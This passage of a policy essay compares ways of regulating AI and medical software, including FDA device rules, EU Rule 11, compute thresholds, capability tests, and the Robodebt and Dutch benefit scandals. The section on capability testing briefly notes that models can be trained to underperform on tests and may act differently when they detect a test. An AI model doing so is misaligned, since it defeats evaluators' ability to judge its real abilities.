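Even if the predicates caused all the extra recalls, banning the worst of them would prevent few recalls. Only 0.8% of the devices in Everhart's sample, about 280, cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls. Raising the recall rate of 280 devices by 9.3 percentage points adds about 26 recalls, of the 4,007 in total. A ban on any predicate with a serious recall in its past would affect more devices, but it would also stop a manufacturer from citing a faulty pump as the predicate for the repaired version.

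Everhart and colleagues also found that devices whose newest predicate was older were slightly less likely to have a recall. This fits the Institute of Medicine's view that long use is some evidence of safety. It also suggests that a predicate too new for its faults to have appeared may be more worrying than one from before 1976.

### The case for 510(k)

Nearly nine in ten of the devices in Everhart's sample had no moderate or serious recall, and more than 99% of those in Dubin's had no recall of the most serious kind. Some fields have even lower recall rates. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 cleared devices had any recall and 0.3% had one of the most serious kind.

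Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, since a company may recall a device just to correct its label, while a bad implant can stay on sale for years. Still, these figures make it hard to believe that 510(k) lets through mostly dangerous products. They also suggest that failures like those of the hips and meshes are rare, though a rare failure can still hurt many people if the device is widely used and hard to remove.

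Fuller review would also take time and staff. In Dubin's study, the FDA cleared about 2,825 devices a year and gave premarket approval to 31. Requiring premarket approval for all of them would have multiplied that part of the agency's work by about 90. Delay can also harm patients. If a better alarm on an infusion pump would prevent 50 deaths a year, holding it back for a three-year trial would lead to 150 preventable deaths, and the trial might reveal nothing that a laboratory test would have missed.

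This drawback is plausible, but nobody knows how large it is. Manufacturers have complained for years that even the 510(k) process is too slow, but the Institute of Medicine found no data that could show whether the process helps or hinders innovation. It also rejected speed of approval as a measure of innovation, because a device that reaches the market quickly is not necessarily an improvement.

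The evidence supports a narrower reform than abolishing 510(k). An equivalence test is reasonable for a wheelchair with a new seat, because a fault will show up soon and the owner can return the chair, but it was a poor way to judge a new combination of materials that would stay in a patient's hip for fifteen years.

### Wellness products

Software can be a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Such software usually goes through the FDA's 510(k) process, and *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that many AI devices therefore reach hospitals with little or no clinical testing. According to Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*, the same paper found more recalls among devices that had not been tested on patients in a prospective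 study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) were recalled, half of them within about 14 months of authorisation.

Much health software avoids review because the FDA does not examine low-risk "general wellness" products as devices. The FDA once sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a wristband that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP presented this as a wellness feature, but the agency replied that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease, however the product is marketed. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that new guidance, issued on 6 January 2026, drops this position. A wearable can now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or even blood glucose without review if the company intends the numbers solely for wellness.

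Suppose two companies sell the same wristband, but one advertises it to "understand your stress and recovery" and the other to "catch high blood pressure early". Only the second is selling a medical device, although a worried customer may read the numbers on either wristband in the same way. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) therefore advises companies to check that their claims, labels and marketing mention only wellness and no particular disease.

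But some limits apply regardless of how a company describes its product. A sensor that goes under the skin cannot qualify, and a product cannot display numbers that look like clinical readings unless the company has validated them.

The guidance also regulates what the product tells its user. The wristband is allowed to suggest that a doctor's evaluation could be helpful, but not to call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, expect this to confuse people. The rule may also make the product less safe, because someone with a dangerous reading would get a vaguer warning so that the wristband could remain a wellness product.

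### Software that advises doctors

Congress created another exemption in 2016, for clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals decide how to treat a patient. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works with medical information of a kind that doctors already understand and accept.
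3. It supports a professional's decision and does not give a specific diagnosis or instruction.
4. It explains the basis of its advice well enough that the professional does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion tests for information asymmetry, since it depends on whether the doctor can check the software's reasoning. The exemption does not cover software for patients, who are less able to check it.

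Until January 2026, the FDA held that software failed the third criterion if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease. The FDA now says it will not enforce the rules against some of this software, for example where only one option is clinically appropriate, but the new guidance does not say that the software passes. Companies get much the same freedom as an exemption would give them, but the agency can withdraw it without asking Congress. Another law firm, Honigman, doubts that the changes amount to a wholesale revision.

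In one of the FDA's examples, a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test needs no review. It would need review if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours or relied on genetic data with no established relevance. These distinctions make sense. A doctor has time to question a ten-year forecast, but may have to act at once on a warning about the next 24 hours.

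The FDA did not say where the line falls between 24 hours and the indefinite future. A company could relabel a 24-hour warning as a seven-day forecast, leave the calculation almost unchanged, and argue that it no longer needs review. Gonzalez and Newberger also point out that a risk score can mislead doctors if nobody has validated it, and that the agency may have put innovation ahead of patient safety.

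### General language models that give medical advice

All these rules assume that a product either has a stated medical purpose or has none. A general language model has no stated medical purpose but can answer almost any medical question. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's criteria for software that is not a device, then gave them a range of clinical scenarios. Both models readily gave the kind of specific advice that would require authorisation if it came from a medical product. No language model had such authorisation at the time.

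The study measured whether the advice was device-like, not whether it was wrong or harmed anyone. Its models are also old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But it shows that an instruction was not enough to keep those models within a category. An ordinary risk calculator has no way to recommend a drug, so its maker can decide that it never will. The provider of a general model, which can recommend drugs, has to find a way to stop it from doing so.

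The FDA has since moved its guidance closer to what the models did. Some of the single recommendations that counted as device-like under the 2022 guidance might now avoid enforcement if they came from software for doctors. Urgent advice would still need review, and the same recommendations might too if they were given to patients.

Providers still disclaim medical use. A more recent review, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, observes that general models come with statements that nobody should use them for clinical decisions, yet more and more members of the public do. It adds that the models probably would not meet the requirements for medical devices. A disclaimer can therefore keep a model outside device law even when its provider knows how people use it. These models are in the same position as the writing aid under the AI Act,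 except that millions of people are already asking them about their symptoms.

### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU took a stricter approach to medical software. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts software by the harm that decisions based on it could cause.

| What a decision based on the software could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
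| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm, where the software informs diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Not applicable, because the software has another medical purpose | I |

A separate part of the rule puts software that monitors bodily processes in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger.

Under the previous law, manufacturers could put much of this software in class I and assess it themselves. An independent body has to examine software in class IIa or above. The program that predicts heart trouble, which needs no review in the United States, is in at least class IIa in the EU. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* describes the same contrast for software that recommends cancer treatments. Rule 11 also affects which AI is high-risk under the AI Act, because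 AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment.

Rule 11 classifies software first by use, meaning what the manufacturer intends it to do, and then by a property, meaning how bad the result could be and whether it could be reversed. The likelihood of harm does not affect the class. Almost any advice about treatment could contribute to a death, so a manufacturer and an assessor can disagree about the class of a fairly modest program.

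Manufacturers have reported higher costs and long waits for assessment, because the independent bodies that assess devices had too little capacity for all those that suddenly needed it. In 2023 the EU gave many older products until the end of 2028 to comply, including software that had moved up from class I. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would return some software to lower classes. The manufacturers' complaints are good evidence of the rule's burden on companies, but they don't show whether patients are safer. That would require comparing the errors of similar software before and after the change.

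General models also fit this system badly. A manufacturer has to identify its device's risks in advance. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this requirement conflicts with the broad abilities a model keeps even after a company adapts it to one medical task. A program that summarises a patient's notes may also suggest a diagnosis if a doctor asks for one.

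A stricter class also doesn't help if nobody enforces it. *New regulatory thinking* reports that chatbots that openly claim to give patients medical advice are on sale in the EU, probably illegally. A provider that makes no such claim can offer the same advice without its chatbot falling into any of the four classes.

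## Would sorting by capability work better?

A general chatbot can give medical advice and stay outside medical device law because its provider never claims that it gives such advice. If the law sorted systems by capability, the provider's claims would not matter. Officials would find out what a model can do for someone determined to misuse it, and would examine the most capable models most closely, whatever products they were part of.

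### The case for examining the model

Supporters of sorting by capability assume that the worst harms require particular abilities, that testers can detect those abilities before release, and that examining a model once takes less work than examining each of the many products that use it.

California's law on advanced models is based on the idea that the worst harms require particular abilities. AGORA's database of AI legislation reproduces it as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer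 or user. A model with only a school textbook's level of biology cannot give expert help with a virus, whether a company sells it as a writing aid or as a laboratory assistant. The law also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

Detecting a system's abilities before release matters more for harms such as biological attacks than for unfair rejections by a CV screener. A regulator can correct a rule after seeing a few hundred unfair rejections, but biological attacks are too destructive to learn from in this way.

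Sorting by capability saves work when several products share a model. If specialists need 200 working days to find out whether a model can write dangerous malware, testing the one model behind the CV screener, the writing aid and the companion takes 200 days, while testing each product from scratch could take 600. There are also few models to test at the highest level of capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so rules aimed at those runs put little burden on the rest of the industry.

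However, testing the model replaces only some of the work on the products. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the vast majority of agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls on other software. But their legal treatment depends on the field they work in, what they do there and whose rights they affect. An agent that screens job applicants and one that writes code may use the same model. A malware test would be informative about both, but somebody would still have to check how the screening agent treats applicants.

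Legislators can base a capability rule on either the amount of computation used to build a model or tests for dangerous abilities. Computation is easy to check but only indirectly related to danger. Tests measure dangerous abilities directly, but they are expensive and their results are uncertain.

### Thresholds on training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argued that training compute was the most suitable measure for picking out general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability, and developers can measure it early, before anyone has a finished model to test. A common estimate for language models is:

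Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The factor of six covers about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to adjust the model afterwards. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold.

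Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. They take more than nine months to reach 10^26, the threshold in California and New York.

*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026) compares the two states' laws, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the EU's new powers.

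| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Effect of company size | None on the threshold | Most duties apply only above $500 million of annual revenue | Same as California |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
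| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Crossing the threshold has much larger consequences in the EU than in California or New York. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them. California mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to do what they have published. New York's original law also required a yearly independent audit and banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed both provisions in March 2026, before the law took effect.

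The revenue test has little to do with danger. It spares companies that may be unable to afford the paperwork, but a young company with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model and avoid most of the duties. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in the law, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

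### How capable models can fall below the line

A compute threshold works only if dangerous models take more computation to train than harmless ones. The best evidence for this is about general performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, cites data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were better at predicting text. But it adds that compute doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. The strong average correlation is therefore less reassuring to a regulator worried about one particular task, such as helping to make biological weapons.

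The correlation has also weakened because models can now do more computation after training. Many models reason at length before they answer, or try several answers and keep the best. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system in 5% of its attempts, and can check whether each attempt has worked. In 50 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This requires no further training, so the model's official compute is unchanged. Repeated attempts are less useful for tasks where success is hard to check, such as designing a poison without a laboratory.

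*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a model that would need 10^26 FLOP of training to have a certain ability in a single pass, but might need only 10^24 if it used more computation when answering. It would then fall below the thresholds in all three laws. Software that gives a model memory and tools can have a similar effect. Erben and colleagues reply that customers usually add these techniques later, so a threshold aimed at developers should not count them. That is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but the threshold then doesn't reflect the model's final ability.

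A developer can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. The small model acquires some of the large model's abilities at much lower cost. New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The March amendment removed this provision, along with a test based on training costs, and left only the count of operations. Both states do count later training by a developer who modifies an existing model, so a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting one long training run into several short ones.

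Training methods improve too. If the computation needed for the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train in one year would take 4 × 10^25 in the next, which is below the American thresholds. Two years after that, it would take 4.4 × 10^24, which is below the European one. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that cheap models will increasingly catch up with expensive ones because each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement. The prediction is theoretical and depends on these diminishing returns, but if it is right, limiting compute will not keep the most advanced abilities scarce.

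Lowering the threshold would bring such models back in, along with many others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a model trained with a record amount of compute has used only a tenth of the new record 20 months later, and ordinary models soon cross a fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and adjusting it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, about as many as officials could examine properly. An older model would then drop out of the category while still being as capable as before. Erben and colleagues justify this partly by suggesting that society adapts, for example by using newer AI to defend against older AI, but society will not adapt equally well to every danger.

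*Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk) requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The threshold in the text was still 10^25 in July 2026. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's technology department must recommend any changes to the state's definitions.

A threshold also depends on honest figures. Regulators in the EU and the United States have relied on developers to report their own compute. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring developers to submit both the parameter estimate and the hardware estimate so that the two can be compared. These can differ by a factor of two even when a developer is honest, so a developer whose best estimate was 1.6 × 10^25 might find a defensible method that gave 0.8 × 10^25. Cloud companies' records would be a better check, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

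For these reasons, most researchers who defend compute thresholds now defend them as a filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the state's law, recommended against using training compute alone because compute doesn't reflect how companies distribute a model or how people adopt it. It suggested that a threshold might work best as an easy way to find developers that deserve a closer look.

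### Testing for dangerous abilities

Testers can examine a model's capabilities more closely by asking it questions that only specialists can answer, or by giving it a practice network to break into. They can also give two groups of novices the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. This last method comes closest to measuring what the model adds, but it needs volunteers, a safe version of the task and several weeks.

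Filtering models by compute makes the testing workload manageable. Suppose developers release 500 general models a year and a full set of tests takes one person 60 working days. Testing every model would take about 136 people working full-time for the year. Testing only the 20 that used the most compute would take five or six. A dangerous small model among the other 480 would go untested unless somebody had another reason to suspect it.

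Test results can be hard to interpret. Testers can confirm that a model is able to do a dangerous task by getting it to do so, but they can't rule the ability out, because a user with a better prompt or better tools may later succeed where they failed. Erben and colleagues also warn that developers can train or instruct a model to do badly on a test, and that the version on sale may differ from the one officials examined. Models that pick up signs of a test may behave differently than they would with real users, which makes good results harder to trust.

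Testers must also know what to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot deal with unknown ways for a model to fail, so it prefers compute thresholds and would use tests to adjust them over time. A compute threshold covers a large model even if nobody has thought of its most dangerous ability, but it doesn't help officials identify that ability.

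Developers now do much of this work themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that require stronger security and tighter controls on release once a model reaches a certain capability. It criticises them for specifying what the developer must do but providing little guidance on which customers may obtain the capability. California's law requires large developers to have such a framework but lets them choose the thresholds. A developer therefore designs the test, runs it and loses money if the model does badly. The German banks had a similar conflict of interest, and their internal models underestimated risk where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold.

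Some of the checking could instead happen while people use the model. Cloud companies could, for example, look for customers who run very large numbers of related queries. Ansari reviewed 20 such methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement and found that 15 were based on technology already in commercial use. But none was adequate against a capable government that ran the model on its own computers. People can also remove a model's built-in controls by retraining it.

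### What Annex XIII adds in the EU

EU legislators anticipated that sorting by compute might miss some models. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can start the process itself or act on a warning from a panel of scientists. It must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first four.

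| Criterion | What the Commission considers | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Size |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | Size and quality |
| (c) | Training compute, or estimates of cost, time or energy | Size |
| (d) | Kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Ability |
| (e) | Test results, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Ability |
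| (f) | Reach in the EU market, presumed to be high with at least 10,000 registered business users | Exposure |
| (g) | Number of registered end users | Exposure |

Criterion (e) comes closest to capability in the sense that matters here. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service, explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. Officials could therefore designate a small model that had become a powerful agent. But the company that builds the agent often connects the tools, and the model's developer may not know which ones its customers have chosen.

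The number of users measures how many people a fault could reach, which is closer to exposure in chemical regulation than to what a model can do. A translation model with 50,000 business customers could meet criterion (f) without being able to help anyone build a weapon. Criteria (f) and (g) may also greatly understate the reach of a model that anyone can download, because people can run it without registering.

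The Annex gives no weights or formula for combining the criteria. In Kaplow's terms, the compute threshold is a rule and Annex XIII is a standard. A developer can tell in advance whether its model will cross 10^25 FLOP, but it cannot be sure how officials will judge a smaller model with good test results and few users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, so the standard can correct errors in both directions.

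CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, describes the compute thresholds as a parallel regime that legislators added to a law about context of use, and as a significant departure from the law's neutral treatment of technologies. Both regimes can still apply to one product, as with the CV screener and the model behind it.

### The United States in 2026

The US government has acted on capability more abruptly. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. By October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

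On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that the department's letter told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to additional safeguards, and that Fable 5 was due to return on 1 July.

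It is unclear how far capability motivated the action. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Lawrence (2026) that the company's reckless response to concerns about vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, which is a complaint about conduct and safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. If so, a rule that applied the same published test to every developer would have avoided part of the problem. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, described the controls as unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took the episode as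 further evidence that companies and officials need a more stable system.

OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request, and *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported growing criticism by the end of June. The episode shows that a government can stop a model within hours without asking what anyone uses it for. It is weak evidence about whether capability tests identify the right models, because nobody outside the government could see what test, if any, officials had applied.

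An act of Congress could set out publicly which models the government may stop and on what grounds. Federal bills to regulate frontier AI had appeared by 2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. In March 2026, Cooley reported that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, which could affect the thresholds in California and New York.

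### Serious harm from simple systems

Sorting by capability would do nothing about harmful systems with very limited capabilities. Two governments have shown how much damage such systems can cause.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office held only annual figures for many people. The scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported.

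A person might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job, and truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights they spent on benefits. Their average income over the year would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would have treated them as hiding A$13,000. It could have demanded benefits back unless they could prove otherwise with payslips that were sometimes years old.

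In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

The calculation takes fewer than 100 arithmetic operations per person. Running it on a million people would take fewer than 10^8 operations, far below the EU's compute threshold of 10^25. No test of dangerous capability would have flagged the system either. A more capable system might even have done less harm, for example if it had read people's payslips and identified when they stopped work.

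The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly in the 2010s. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

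The score was only part of the problem. Many investigations began with suspicions about a whole childcare agency. For years, officials also applied the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove a small payment might have to return the entire year's benefit, often more than €10,000. A fairer model would have spared some parents an investigation but would not have changed how officials treated the parents they did investigate. The model's technical ability was modest, and it was dangerous because of what officials did with its scores.

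Supporters of capability rules can reply that their argument concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that a benefits office's software can be left to another law. This is a fair defence of having a capability rule, but it means that such a rule could not replace the list of uses. The harm left to other laws can also be as large as the harm a capability rule covers. The Australian government wrongly claimed more than US$1 billion, a sum as large as California's threshold for catastrophic damage, but California's law would not count it because no frontier model was involved.

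The EU's list of uses would work better in the Dutch case. It includes systems that judge eligibility for public benefits. The tax authority could not have claimed the exemption for minor tasks, because a model that scores parents is profiling them. The list would probably not cover Robodebt either, because the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing by 26 is such a rule. To cover it, legislators would have to define the use without requiring that the system be AI.

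Capability is a good basis for choosing which systems to examine when a harm requires rare expertise. Few people can design a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, so a model that supplies the missing knowledge increases the danger and is worth examining whatever its developer says it is for. The Australian and Dutch officials needed no rare expertise. They already had the power to demand money from families, and a very simple program was enough to misdirect that power.

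## Can information asymmetry decide which systems to examine?

The Australian and Dutch benefits programs were simple, but the families they harmed had little way of finding out how the programs worked. Under a rule based on information asymmetry, officials would examine such systems for that reason. Economists have studied information asymmetry since 1970, and their work gives officials reasons to step in and one reason to leave the matter to the courts.

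### Used cars and car repairs

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. The cars still for sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

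The market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer on average, so buyers won't pay 1. At a price of 0.6, the average quality falls to 0.3 and the average value to a buyer falls to 0.45. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

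Employers who cannot tell a fair CV screener from a careless one may create a similar market, in which a vendor that pays for thorough tests cannot charge more than one that skips them. Akerlof listed some market and government remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee or a brand works best if the customer eventually discovers the quality, as most car owners do.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for products and services whose quality some customers never discover. *The Economics of Credence Goods* contrasts them with clothes, which people can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. When a mechanic replaces an engine that only needed adjusting, the car runs well and the owner notices nothing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and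 Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. This may be because experts sell more to people who cannot check their advice, or because doctors' families are healthier.

A CV screener is close to a credence good, because the employer meets the applicants the screener recommends but never learns how well the rejected ones would have done.

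Economists disagree about whether competition can keep such sellers honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that it can if customers are alike, if it is much cheaper for one expert to do both the diagnosis and the repair, and if customers can either verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for doing too little. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, found that some fraud always persists. The customers in their model cannot judge what they needed even afterwards, and some find it harder than others to shop around, so the two results may differ mainly because their assumptions do. Legislators can make products easier to verify and sellers easier to sue, though they cannot make customers alike.

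### When rules work better than lawsuits

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) compares safety rules that apply before any accident with liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards. The choice between them depends on four conditions.

| Condition | Favours rules beforehand | Favours liability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The regulator knows more | The firm knows more |
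| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed the firm's assets | The firm could pay in full |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims cannot trace the harm, or it is thinly spread | Victims know whom to sue |
| Administrative cost | Inspections are cheap | Harm is rare, so courts have few cases |

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put some of this into a formula. A firm that faces only liability chooses its precautions to minimise:

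Cost of precautions + probability of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose an accident would do 100 million of harm, the firm has assets of 20 million, and victims have a 10% chance of suing successfully. If the accident happens, the firm expects to pay 10% of 20 million, or 2 million. It will therefore take precautions suited to an accident one-fiftieth as harmful. A rule that required the right precautions would not depend on the firm's wealth or on whether victims sue successfully.

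But the first condition counts against using information asymmetry as a reason for regulation. If a provider understands its risks better than the regulator does, Shavell counts this in favour of liability, because the provider can fit its precautions to its own product. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard based on the average risk, so safe firms take too much precaution and dangerous ones too little.

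Shavell usually favored combining liability and regulation. The regulator sets a lower minimum standard than it would without liability, and the threat of lawsuits leads riskier firms to do more. Regulators may also know something that no single firm does. An authority that received incident reports from every provider could notice a fault that each had seen only once. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, add that courts make mistakes, which can make it worthwhile to gather information about how risky firms are before anyone sues. This supports a duty to produce evidence more clearly than it supports detailed rules on how to build a product.

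Liability also works only if victims know enough to sue. So although a provider knowing more than the regulator is a reason to prefer liability to rules, a deployer knowing more than the person affected is a reason to prefer rules. A law that treated both as "information asymmetry" would group together problems that call for different remedies.

### What regulators know about providers

The information gap between a provider and a regulator depends on how much an independent examiner can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance that could serve as a rough measure of this gap. It places the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant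 deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Most outside assessments still use only public information and public products.

Public information about AI models is scarce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score was about 41, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, who uses their models, and what effects the models have.

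The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the drop is poor evidence of growing secrecy because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, left only nine unchanged, made several stricter and assessed some new companies. Individual cases are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, published the amount of computation behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index also measures what the public can see, and a regulator with legal powers may see much more. Its scores are a poor guide to danger too. Midjourney, which makes images, scored well below Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so a regulator that started with the lowest scores would examine it first, even though the other three companies' models are far more likely to help someone attack a computer network.

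Audits are the best remedy for most of this gap. Publishing everything would help attackers and competitors, and few readers could interpret it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent experts to examine confidential material and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. California's law on advanced models takes a step in this direction, and Illinois has since passed a similar law. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California's law relies on developers to design and disclose their own safety practices and on public bodies to check them. Singer and colleagues think the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

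Approval before release is a stronger remedy, and it makes most sense where Shavell's other conditions also support it, for example when a failure could do more harm than the company could pay for. But approval requires officials who can judge the evidence. If they understand much less than the applicant, they may end up relying on the applicant's opinion.

### What deployers can check

An employer choosing a CV screener needs to know how often it makes mistakes, and for whom. Suppose a vendor advertises 95% accuracy. If 5% of applicants have foreign qualifications, the screener could misjudge all of them and no one else, and the claim would still be true.

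Published test results show how large this information gap is if the buyer can repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that developers of general models publish many test results but often say too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce them. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions may score well even if it performs badly in practice.

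A duty to produce data fits this gap better than a general duty to be open, because the vendor may never have measured what the employer needs to know. The law could require the vendor to report error rates for each important group of applicants and the number of cases behind each rate. It could also make the vendor liable if the screener did much worse than advertised. Either rule would help meet Dulleck and Kerschbamer's condition that customers can verify quality or hold the seller liable.

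### What affected people know

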